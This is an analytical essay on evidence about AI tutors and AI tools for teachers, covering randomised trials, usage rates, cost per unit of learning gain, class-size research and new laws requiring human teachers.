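Sal Khan welcomed the trial, which his organisation did not run. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that people should focus on the 0.14 SD, because the pupils were behind and the control classes already had other software. His point about the control classes is fair. But he says the researchers got 0.14 by isolating the pupils who stayed for the whole second year, when they got it by scaling up the average for everyone in the trial. Comparing only the pupils who stayed would have been misleading, because the pupils who did best were the ones who left. For a district that wants to know the gain per pupil enrolled, the relevant estimate is 0.06 to 0.08 SD.

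Khan agrees that pupils ignored the tutor. He called it "a non-event" for a lot of students in an interview published by the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, and compared it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for pupils to ask for help. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that the first version relied on pupils to notice that they needed help and to know how to ask for it.

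In 2026 Khan Academy rebuilt Khanmigo into the practice page. If a pupil asks for help before trying a problem, Khanmigo now offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer it opens by itself and works through the problem with her. Khan told Barshay that he also plans to let a problem redone with Khanmigo count towards the correct answers a pupil needs. Khan Academy says pupils on the new site build weekly streaks and earn gems, which count towards challenges for the whole class.

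The redesign reached districts only after the trial had ended. In an earlier change in the same direction, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's window open by default on 29 January 2026, but pupils were no more likely to write to it than before. The mastery-practice trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues in the same district had a more encouraging result. The AI tutor also appeared unprompted in that trial, but some pupils had to answer correctly before they could move on. Chalkbeat reports that pupils with the AI got through fewer problems but answered them more accurately. Making help visible does not seem to be enough, and it may also have to be awkward to skip.

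### Two minutes a week

Pupils in Tennessee practised because the software was on their timetable every day. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found much lower usage in two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor, with 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5. One district offered the tutor after school and the other during the school day. The plan was for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the company behind the software said that benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

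Some pupils worked alone, and others worked in groups of two to five with a human helper. The helpers, who didn't teach reading, were after-school staff in one district and middle-school pupils who were good at English in the other. They checked in with the group for about ten minutes, kept everyone working while the software taught for 15 minutes, and finished with a short reflection.

| | After school | During school |
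|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra minutes over the whole programme | 22 | 98 |

Pupils with a helper read 71% to 80% more stories, but in the after-school group that meant an increase from only 0.28 stories a week to 0.48. Reading scores did not improve in either district. As Robinson told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, the pupils used the software far less than they would have needed to, so the trials can't show whether it works.

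We also don't know whether the children themselves were refusing to use the tutor, since a six-year-old probably doesn't decide alone whether to open a program during class. In the weeks when pupils used it, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other, but in most weeks they didn't log on at all. Robinson suggests that teachers may have told pupils to do something else, which could have been just as useful.

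### The five-percent problem

Ed-tech researchers call this pattern the five-percent problem, a term from a 2024 article by Laurence Holt in *Education Next*. A program may work well for pupils who use it as directed, but only about 5% of pupils do. Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, gives an example from Utah. Young children at risk of falling behind in reading who used Amira, an AI reading tutor, did better than similar children who did not. But only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk children, about 3%, used it for the recommended time.

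Low usage shrinks the average gain. If a program raises scores by 0.3 SD for 5% of pupils and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.015 SD. Results for only the pupils who use the program as instructed make it look better than it is, because those few pupils are unusual. In Robinson's trials, the pupils who used the software tended to be higher achievers already and were less likely to receive special education.

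Goblins, a maths tutor, did better than most at getting pupils to take part. In 2025–26, a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 middle-school pupils access to it. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped pupils through typed chat, a shared whiteboard or speech. Barshay reports that about half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and that these pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, the dosage that most such programs recommend, so by that measure Goblins also had the five-percent problem.

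The pupils weren't randomly assigned, so keener pupils may account for much of the difference. The size of the gain also suggests this. A pupil who solved 50 problems in a year at, say, five minutes each practised for about four hours. At the gain per hour found in the Tennessee trial, that would raise scores by about 0.03 SD. Some pupils did more than the minimum, and problems picked by a teacher may help more than problems picked by software, but 0.11 SD is still a large gain for so little practice.

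The non-profit Accelerate paid for this study and other evaluations of AI tools, which together cover about 21,000 pupils in 14 states. All of them compare users with similar non-users. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, none of them from American schools. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial of Goblins.

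### Whether motivation is the part that needs a person

Many people in the field have concluded that software can explain material to students but only people can motivate them. Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* recalls a 2023 essay in which a tutoring expert predicted that AI could transform learning for motivated children and be "mere meh" for the rest. Wendy Graham, a teacher in New Mexico whose son refused to try Amira, told Jacobson: "Kids don't do their best for robots; kids do their best for people." If this is right, it matters for cost disease, because motivating students would take as much labour as ever even if explaining became almost free.

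Getting a pupil to sit down and work is a different problem from getting her to talk about what she doesn't understand, and schools already know how to do the first. In Tennessee, a timetable and an adult in the room were enough to get pupils still in the sessions in the second year to practise for about 45 minutes a week. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. The adult needed authority more than skill at explaining fractions, and one adult can have authority over a whole class.

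Getting pupils to talk is harder, and human tutors have an advantage here because pupils find it uncomfortable to say nothing when a person asks a question and waits. With an AI tutor, they can close the chat window without being rude to anyone.

Robinson's trials suggest that a friendly helper is not enough to get pupils to use tutoring software much more. The helpers' job was to motivate pupils, but they added about a minute of use a week in one district and four in the other. Perhaps a helper needs to know the pupils well, or to have some say over how they spend their time. Pupils using Goblins could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and Jing Liu, who led that study, thinks this is part of why they took part. If so, the software relied on the teacher's relationship with the class, which is possible only while the class has a teacher.

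Google DeepMind (2026) reports the best result so far for AI in ordinary lessons, a gain of 0.258 SD in maths after eight weeks with the tutoring mode of its Gemini model. Google trained the teachers, who went around the room helping pairs of pupils as they worked, so use didn't depend on pupils choosing to ask a chatbot for help. The trial is short and comes from the company that makes the product, but it suggests that putting a teacher in charge can solve the problem of low use.

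Pupils may not always need a person to motivate them. Khanmigo in the Tennessee trial was a text box with little information about the pupil, and AI tutors that can speak and follow a pupil's writing as she works are only now reaching schools. So far, though, every programme that got ordinary schoolchildren to make substantial use of an AI tutor also had an adult who required it.

### What 0.1 SD costs

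At about $15 per pupil per year, the software costs $19 per 0.1 SD if pupils gain 0.08 SD, and $25 if they gain 0.06 SD. Saga's human tutoring costs $1,250 to $1,600 per 0.1 SD, so the software looks 50 to 85 times cheaper.

That comparison leaves out the cost of the adult who runs each session. Hamilton County was already paying someone to run its remedial sessions and kept doing so during the trial, so Oreopoulos and Low count only the licence as an extra cost. That is the right sum for a district that already has such sessions, but a district without them must also pay for the adult. If she earns $40 an hour and runs a half-hour session 180 days a year, her time costs $3,600, or $600 for each pupil in a group of six.

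| What the district pays for | Cost per pupil | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Licence only, in sessions it already runs | $15 | $19–25 |
| Licence and an adult for every 6 pupils | $615 | at most $770–1,025 |
| Licence and an adult for every 25 pupils, if pupils learned as much | $159 | at most $200–265 |
| Saga's daily human tutoring | about $3,500 | $1,250–1,600 |

The middle rows are marked "at most" because the 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the gain over other remedial sessions, which presumably taught the pupils something too. Adding a software session where there was none would therefore raise scores by more. But software with an adult for every six pupils is far from 50 times cheaper than tutoring. It might be two to four times cheaper.

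The adult accounts for $600 of the $615, or 98%. A remedial session with an AI tutor is already close to the end state of an asymptotically stagnant service, in which almost the whole cost is human time. A free licence would save only 2%, and one year of 2% wage growth would cancel most of that saving. Only larger groups would cut the cost substantially, and nobody in Tennessee tested whether pupils in a group of 25 with one adult would practise as much as pupils in a group of six.

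### Licence prices and running costs

The $15 is at the lower end of what schools pay. Duval County in Florida agreed to pay $100,000 for about 2,600 pupils to use Amira, or $38 each, with half of it depending on their progress. Iowa spent $3 million on Amira licences for nearly 250 schools, about $12,000 a school. Skye, a maths tutor that pupils talk to, starts at $5,000 a year per school, according to *Best AI math tutor for schools (2026)* (2026), a page by its competitor Goblins. That is $10 a pupil in a school of 500.

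When few pupils use a tool, its price per pupil with access understates its cost per user. If Utah had paid Duval's price for all 8,036 of its at-risk readers, it would have spent about $309,000, or $1,240 for each of the 249 who put in the recommended time. For that amount per pupil, Saga's tutors raise scores by about 0.1 SD. Some legislators have become warier. North Carolina's 2027 budget includes $500,000 for Khanmigo, down from the $10 million lawmakers first proposed.

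Running the model is currently a small part of the price. At 168 messages per pupil, a $15 licence comes to 9 cents a message. If each reply cost a full cent to generate, a pupil's replies would cost less than $2 a year. A pupil who sent one message a minute throughout the 135 hours of Saga's timetable would need 8,100 replies, which would cost $81 at the same rate. That is about five times the licence fee but still a tiny fraction of a tutor's pay. So if pupils start using AI tutors the way their makers hope, prices may have to rise, but the increase would be small compared with the cost of the adult in the room.

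### Why a district can't just buy more

The cost of $25 per 0.1 SD applies only to a pupil's first licence. A second adds nothing, because the first already lets her practise as much as she likes. The figure therefore can't be scaled up to the $3,500 that Saga charges for one place, which would imply an absurd gain of 14 SD.

A pupil's gains are limited by the number of hours she actually works. Matching Saga's 0.28 SD at 0.0072 SD per hour would take about 39 hours of practice a year. Pupils who stayed in the Tennessee sessions logged about 18 in the second year, although the timetable allowed more than two hours a week. Assemblies, tests, absences and other interruptions took much of the rest. Doubling the practice would add nothing to a district's licence costs, but the district would need staff to protect the sessions and keep pupils working.

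Even then, the second 20 hours may help less than the first. Pupils who were new to the programme in its second year gained about 0.22 SD, while those in their own second year gained about 0.09 SD. The groups are small and Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory, but we would expect this result if some of the benefit came from filling gaps that a pupil only needs to fill once. A human tutor costs much more for the same gain, at $1,250 per 0.1 SD, but still produces a larger gain for one pupil than any number of licences has so far.

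## AI as an assistant to tutors and teachers

Pupils who ignore a chatbot usually answer a person, so some tutoring companies have kept their human tutors and given the AI to them rather than to the pupils. An hour of a tutor's time costs as much as before, so productivity can rise only if pupils learn more in that hour or one tutor helps more pupils at once.

### Suggestions while the tutor is teaching

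*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool of this kind with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button that sends the last few messages, with names removed, to a language model. Researchers developed the model's instructions by asking experienced teachers to think aloud about pupils' errors. The tutor then sees three possible replies and can send one, edit it, ask for a different strategy or ignore them all. For example, if a pupil has written 3x + 2 = 15, the tutor might otherwise reply "Good try, please check again", but the tool could suggest asking what the 3 multiplies.

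The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States, with pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in maths. FEV matched pupils to whichever tutor was free, so Wang and colleagues randomised the tutors instead of the pupils, giving the tool to about half of the 783 tutors. They compared 4,136 sessions. Pupils had to pass a short quiz on each topic before moving on, and they passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. Among the tutors whom FEV rated lowest, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The gains were smaller for tutors with higher ratings.

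Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors with access used it in fewer than three sessions out of ten. These tutors were more likely than those without access to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and less likely to give generic praise. Some complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying.

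The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, while coaching a teacher costs at least $4,800. There was no significant gain on the year-end maths test, the planned main outcome, but a gain would have been hard to detect because most pupils had sessions with tutors who used the tool and tutors who didn't. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would produce a gain of 0.024 SD. That is good value for $20, but it is about a twelfth of what pupils gained from Saga's daily tutoring.

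### Messages that the tutor only has to approve

AI can also draft all of a tutor's messages for the tutor to check. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Eedi is a maths practice platform, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. In about half of the chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor could send the draft, edit it or replace it.

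| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right at the second try | First question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage on new problems could be due to chance, since the plausible range is −1.4 to +12.4 points. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that the AI drafts were much worse than what the tutors would have written. However, the outcome was a single question that the pupil answered on the same day.

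Tutors sent 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, usually to delete an emoji. The drafts contained five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors most often edited to change the pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. One tutor missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

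### How many pupils one tutor could supervise

Even if three quarters of the drafts need no changes, a tutor has to read all of them to find the ones that do. Suppose that reading the pupil's message and checking the draft takes half as long as writing a reply, and that she has to write 24% of the replies herself. She then spends 74% as much time as before (0.5 + 0.24), so she can help about a third more pupils rather than four times as many.

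The trial couldn't measure this, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching alone within the same hour. Afterwards the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played pupils. A new chat began every minute until the tutor asked for help or left a pupil waiting too long. Tutors handled 2.3 chats at once alone and 3.5 with LearnLM.

The chats with LearnLM also took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, perhaps because of the extra questions. The number of sessions per hour therefore rose only from 35 to 41. At the average UK price for online tutoring, about £35 an hour, the cost of a session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, or by 13.6%. Wage growth of 2% a year would cancel that saving in a little over seven years. The AI accounted for less than half a penny of the 86p, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

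A much bigger saving would require tutors to stop reading every message. Sessions had about eight messages, and if the edits fell at random, only 12% of sessions would have gone through without a real change. In practice the edits probably cluster in the difficult conversations, and newer models should need fewer of them. One tutor might then watch dozens of chats and join only those that go wrong. The trial didn't test what happens to pupils when the drafts that tutors would have changed are sent unedited. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) take the share of edited messages as a sign that even specially tuned models may still need human oversight. The frustrated pupils are better evidence for this than the factual errors, since there was only about one error for every 90 sessions.

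Pupils may also behave differently without a human tutor. Every pupil in the trial knew they were chatting with a tutor who might be using AI. Vanacore and colleagues point out that some students may react differently to the same words if they come from an AI, and the pupils in Tennessee found it easy to ignore Khanmigo. The approved drafts show that LearnLM can write what a good tutor would write, but they don't show that pupils would keep answering it without a tutor there.

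### Sending the tutor to whoever is stuck

In the mixed version of Saga's programme, pupils alternated between a day with a tutor and a day on practice software. Another approach is to keep the whole class on the software and have tutors drop in. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied this in three American middle schools, where tutors joined pupils by video once a week during maths practice. Each tutor covered four to eight pupils. In two schools the tutors took the pupils in turn, and in the third a dashboard showed them who was idle or struggling.

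A dashboard is useful because the pupils who ask for help are often the confident ones. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier short study in which a similar system led classroom teachers to shift their attention to the pupils who knew least, and learning gains tripled.

Pupils with tutors used the software more and became more proficient than those who had only the software. This cost about $700 per pupil a year, a fifth of the price of a Saga place. But the researchers didn't assign pupils at random, and most of the evidence came from the software's own data, so the cost of a 0.1 SD gain from this approach is still unknown. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reviews such programmes and describes trials with remote tutors in which pupils who reached the recommended dosage gained 0.26 SD, about as much as with in-person tutoring. But many pupils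 did not reach that dosage, and those who did were probably keener to begin with.

### How much time teachers save

Schools employ far more teachers than tutors, and most teachers now use AI for their own work. The newest trial of how much time this saves them took place in England. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds school experiments, published the results in October 2026 as *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. The trial involved 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. Half were encouraged to plan lessons with Aila, an AI assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, and the rest were told not to use it but could use other AI tools. Over ten weeks, the Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on planning and preparing resources, 49 minutes less than the other group.

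The 49-minute saving is a little puzzling. *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons. Someone who teaches 25 lessons a week would have used it for fewer than two, and teachers in the comparison group spent only about eight minutes preparing an average lesson. Perhaps teachers used the tool for lessons they had to write from scratch, which take much longer. Teachers also recorded their own hours and knew which group they were in, so they may have overestimated the saving.

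An earlier trial by the same foundation found a similar proportional time saving. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet et al., 2024) compared 259 science teachers, some of whom used ChatGPT while the others planned without AI. According to the education magazine Tes, the ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week preparing lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, compared with 81 minutes for the others. In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by.

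Teachers' own estimates are several times higher. Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* reported that, according to Oak, about 60 teachers who had worked with Aila were saving around three and a half hours a week. The best-known American figure is 5.9 hours a week, or six weeks over a school year, from a 2025 Gallup survey publicised in the Walton Family Foundation's *Six Weeks*. That figure covers all kinds of work, but only for teachers who use AI regularly, and it relies on their guesses about how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The trials are a better guide to what happens when a school gives teachers an AI tool.

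Both trials measured only preparation, so none of this is good evidence on marking or paperwork. Vanacore and colleagues' review describes promising results for AI marking of short answers and essays, but the marks don't always agree with a human's. If teachers have to check the marks, they save less time, as Eedi's tutors did when they had to check the AI's work.

### Where the saved time goes

Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, reports on a British poll of 1,033 teachers published in August 2026. About 80% used AI regularly, twice as many as a year before. Of those, 51% said that it had reduced their workload, but only 35% were working fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours as before and 4% worked more. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports that the freed time is going into other work.

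Official figures are consistent with this. In November 2026, Chantler-Hicks reported in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* that teachers in the government's annual survey for England still worked nearly 50 hours a week, about the same as the year before. Their hours might have risen without AI, so AI may still have saved them time. A change of 49 minutes, less than 2% of a 50-hour week, would also be easy to miss.

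Some of the time AI saves teachers does seem to reach pupils. In an American Gallup survey from October 2026, 59% of school staff had used AI in the previous school year, and 64% of the teachers among them said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026). Only 7% said it cost them time (Utecht, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, 2026). Surveys can't show whether the pupils learned more as a result.

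### When easier planning makes lessons worse

Saving time raises productivity only if the lessons stay as good. In the Aila trial, independent teachers judged the lesson resources to be no worse than those of the comparison group. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), the Stanford review that found 20 strong studies, likewise concluded that AI cuts planning time without lowering lesson quality. The review only runs to October 2025, though, and a lesson can be poor even when its worksheets are good.

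In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some of the 193 teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. The other teachers worked as usual and could use any other AI. After ten weeks, pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less interesting, enjoyable and important, a fall in motivation of 0.11 SD. Exam results didn't change on average, but according to Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, they fell by 0.129 SD among pupils whose teachers had got weaker results before the trial.

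Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that strong teachers may treat the AI's output as a first draft while weak ones use it unchanged. He and his colleagues didn't observe any lessons, so this is a guess, but it fits the chat logs, in which the median conversation contained only two requests from the teacher. The loss among weaker teachers' pupils was found in one subgroup over one term, so it needs to be replicated.

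AI helped the weakest tutors most in the American trial but hurt the pupils of the weakest teachers in Turkey, perhaps because the tools did different jobs. Tutor CoPilot offered a choice of replies to a mistake the tutor had just seen, so the tutor still had to think about that pupil. The Turkish assistant mostly wrote notes, exercises and exams before the lesson, which a teacher could use without thinking about any particular pupil. The contrast could also come from the outcomes measured, since Tutor CoPilot's gains were on short quizzes and the Turkish losses were on external exams. If the tools are the reason, schools gain most from AI that helps during teaching, but this kind of AI saves teachers no time.

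### When a better hour lowers the cost

When a tutor's pupils learn more in the same hour, the tutor has become more productive and a given amount of learning costs less. But buyers spend less only if they can then buy fewer hours.

Tutor CoPilot could let a district get the same results from tutoring for less money. Suppose a pupil has to pass 30 topics and has the same chance of passing in every session. Raising the pass rate from 62% to 66% cuts the number of sessions she needs from about 48 to about 45. A district that pays by the session can stop after 45 and save 6%. If it buys 48 anyway, the pupil covers another topic or two. Either way, the gain happens only once, and wage growth of 2% a year would offset it in about three years.

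The school year has a fixed number of days, so pupils who learn the material early still attend until summer. If AI makes every lesson 6% more effective, the school gets more learning for its money, but its cost per pupil stays the same. This is progress against cost disease if we measure the cost of a given amount of learning, but not if we measure spending per pupil.

Saving teachers time does not directly cut a school's costs, because schools pay teachers a salary. A teacher who works 49 minutes less a week earns about 1.7% more per hour. The school could save money if this made the job attractive enough for it to hold back a pay rise, but the gain is worth less than one year's wage growth. Even if AI did all the preparation that teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group did by hand, it would free only 3.3 hours of a 50-hour week, or about 7%.

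In a school with 60 teachers, saving 49 minutes each a week adds up to 49 hours, almost exactly one teacher's job. But that time is spread across 60 people who still have classes to teach, and much of it is probably in the evenings. To save a salary, the school would have to give the departing teacher's lessons to the other 59, and those lessons take as long to teach as before.

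## Whether schools can employ fewer teachers

A school spends less on teaching only when each salary covers more pupils. Suppose a teacher costs $100,000 a year in pay and benefits. Teaching then costs $6,250 a pupil at 16 pupils per teacher, which is close to the American ratio, and $5,000 at 20. The $1,250 difference is about 7% of what American public schools spend on each pupil, and more than 80 times the $15 that Khan Academy's AI tutor costs. A district could pay for that licence by letting its ratio rise from 16 to 16.04.

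Even a big rise in the ratio is a one-off gain. If teachers' pay grows by 2% a year, it eventually uses up the saving:

| Pupils per teacher | Teaching cost per pupil | Saving compared with 16 | Years of pay growth it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $6,250 | – | – |
| 18 | $5,556 | $694 | 6 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $1,250 | 11 |
| 24 | $4,167 | $2,083 | 20 |
| 32 | $3,125 | $3,125 | 35 |

To keep the cost per pupil flat, a district would have to keep moving down this table.

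The ratio of pupils to teachers is lower than the size of a typical class, because teachers have free periods and some work with only a few disabled children at a time. Raising the ratio from 16 to 20 might mean increasing class sizes from 20 to 25.

### What pupils lose in a bigger class

The best-known experiment on class size is Project STAR, which Tennessee ran from 1985 to 1989. It randomly assigned about 11,600 children in kindergarten through third grade, at some 80 schools, to a class of 13 to 17 pupils, a class of 22 to 25, or a class of 22 to 25 with a full-time aide. Children in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and poor and Black children gained more than others. Adding an aide made almost no difference to scores.

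Eric Hanushek, the best-known critic of the experiment, points out that nearly all of the gain appeared in a child's first year in a small class, although the state paid for four. Nobody tested the children before the experiment began, fewer than half of the kindergarten pupils were still in it by third grade, and about a tenth moved between small and regular classes each year. Alan Krueger reanalysed the data in 1999, allowing for these moves, and still found a gain of about four percentile points in the first year and about one more in each later year.

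The economist Caroline Hoxby studied Connecticut schools where class sizes varied only because more children were born in some years than in others, and found that class size had no effect on achievement. Teachers in Tennessee knew they were in an experiment that might lead to permanently smaller classes, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

STAR's small and regular classes differed by about seven pupils, so each extra pupil lowered scores by roughly 0.03 SD. At that rate, going from 20 pupils to 25 would lower them by about 0.15 SD. If Hoxby is right, it would have no effect. An AI tutor would therefore have to add between nothing and 0.15 SD to leave pupils where they were. The 0.06 to 0.08 SD gain in the Khanmigo trial would offset about half of the higher figure, and the 0.258 SD that Google DeepMind reported would more than offset it. But in both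 trials an adult supervised groups of ordinary size or smaller, and pupils might use the software less in a bigger class. None of the trials so far has compared classes of 25 with an AI tutor to classes of 20 without one, which would settle the question.

In 1996, California paid schools to cut classes in the early grades from about 30 pupils to 20. Schools had to hire so many beginners that their inexperience cancelled part of the benefit. A district that needs fewer teachers could in principle keep only its best, which might offset some of the harm from larger classes.

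### Why the ratio stays low

Schools also look after children while their parents work. Even if software teaches a day's maths and reading in two hours, somebody still has to be with the children for the other four or five hours of the school day. One adult can watch more than 16 children, but probably not 50, and the limit is lower if some of the children are violent.

Many American states also limit class size by law. Florida's voters put caps into the state constitution in 2002, at 18 pupils up to third grade, 22 up to eighth grade and 25 in high school. Texas allows 22 up to fourth grade unless a district gets a waiver. In states like these, a school with full classrooms can't raise its ratio of pupils to teachers much, however good its software is.

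Union contracts often add their own class-size caps, or give teachers extra pay for every pupil above a set number. Many also reduce the savings from cutting posts, because they make districts lay off the newest teachers first, and these are the lowest paid. If a school loses four of its 20 teachers and each cost $75,000 instead of the average $100,000, it saves $300,000 rather than $400,000. Layoffs by seniority also prevent the school from choosing to keep its best teachers.

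A school could instead keep the same number of adults but hire lower-paid ones. If software did all the explaining, an aide who cost $50,000 could supervise 16 pupils for $3,125 each, which would save as much as doubling the number of pupils per teacher. Licensing rules mostly prevent this, since public schools generally need a licensed teacher to be responsible for each class.

Parents influence whether schools can employ fewer teachers, because they vote for the people who set the rules. In a Century Foundation survey reported by Jacobson, nearly half of Americans wanted schools to keep AI use in the classroom to a minimum. The North Little Rock district in Arkansas has tested an AI reading program, but it tells its teachers that any extra help for a struggling reader must come from a human teacher. Las Cruces in New Mexico said it would stop using Amira's tutoring after parents objected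 to the program's recordings of children's voices.

### Laws that require a human

Legislators have begun to write this preference into law. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2148 on 30 June 2026. According to EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026), it requires the staff and contractors of public schools to be "natural people" from January 2027. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026), went much further. It would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring educators to use educational technology, and from using AI-generated information to discipline or dismiss them. Legislators cut most of this because they worried about how it would work in practice.

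The bill's author, Al Muratsuchi, said he wanted to protect teachers' jobs as well as their professional judgment. The California Federation of Teachers said, in an analysis published by the California Legislature, that AI "does now and always will fall far short" of a trained and experienced teacher. If that were certain, the law would hardly be needed, since it matters most if AI becomes good enough, or cheap enough, that schools want to replace teachers with it.

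In August 2025, Illinois passed a similar law that bars community colleges from replacing faculty with AI but lets faculty use it. The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* quotes an opponent who thought the law too vague to work, while other critics said it would hold back innovation. By June 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills on AI in the classroom across 27 states, and 11 of the bills had become law. A South Carolina bill would ban AI from replacing licensed teachers in core lessons or grading, and would tie compliance to participation in state-funded education programs. Oklahoma's new law requires educators to direct any use of AI and lets parents opt their children out of AI tools without academic penalty.

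These laws probably do less to protect teaching jobs than the older caps on class size. California's law requires the staff to be human but sets no minimum number, so it would not stop a district from putting 32 children in a room with one teacher and an AI tutor. It mainly rules out schools with no teachers, which hardly anyone in public education is proposing.

### What unions and reformers want

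American teachers' unions are not trying to keep AI out of schools. The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest, says that technology "will never, and should never, replace human interaction" but that teachers must adapt to it (quoted in Sexton 2026, *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education*, a memo for the think tank Third Way). Sexton largely agrees. He wants AI to free teachers for discussion, projects and individual support, and doesn't expect demand for human labour in education to fall in the medium term.

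The AFT also runs a training academy that AI companies pay for. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) reports that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, which OpenAI says is about one in ten US teachers, so the funding comes to less than $60 a teacher. Education Week (2026) reports that teachers run the sessions with limited help from the developers. The National Education Association, the largest union, accepted $325,000 from Microsoft.

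The union and the AI companies have fairly compatible interests. The union gains some influence over how its members use AI, and the companies gain an introduction to future customers. A company that sells licences per pupil earns the same whether a school has 16 pupils per teacher or 20, so it loses little by promising that teachers will stay. But a union that takes money from AI companies may find it harder to tell its members that a product doesn't work.

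Reformers who want more pupils per teacher disagree about where the savings should go. Suppose a school with 320 pupils cuts its teachers from 20 to 16 and saves $400,000 a year. Wherever the money goes, four teachers lose their jobs and classes get bigger.

School spending falls only if the money goes back to taxpayers, who then keep $1,250 per pupil. In that case, pupils get only the software to make up for the crowding, and the remaining teachers do more work for the same pay.

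Others would pay the remaining teachers more. Hanushek has long argued that schools would do better to spend money on good teachers than on small classes. Public Impact, a consultancy in North Carolina, promotes staffing plans in which excellent teachers lead teams, reach more pupils and earn more out of the existing budget. In the example, each of the 16 teachers could get a 25% raise, which would shrink the 25.2% gap between their pay and that of comparable graduates to about 6.5%, close to where it was in 1996. The school would spend the same per pupil, so taxpayers would save nothing, but teachers' pay would be almost back in line with other jobs. Manufacturers routinely raise pay without raising the cost of each unit, but cost disease normally prevents schools from doing the same.

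A school could also spend the money on tutors. At Saga's price of about $3,500 a place, $400,000 would buy daily maths tutoring for 114 of the 320 pupils. If each gained 0.28 SD, the average across the school would rise by 0.10 SD in maths. That is less than the 0.15 SD that pupils would lose in the bigger classes if STAR's estimate is right, and the tutoring wouldn't help with reading. Replacing teachers with tutors therefore makes sense only if the critics of STAR are at least partly right, or if the school aims the tutoring at the pupils who most need it.

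### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea made the largest national attempt to put AI into ordinary lessons. Its government planned to introduce AI textbooks that adapt to each pupil, beginning in March 2025 with English, maths and computing. It never meant them to replace teachers. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports that the ministry set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers to use digital technology. That is more than the roughly $580 million (a little over 800 billion won) that publishers said they had invested in the textbooks.

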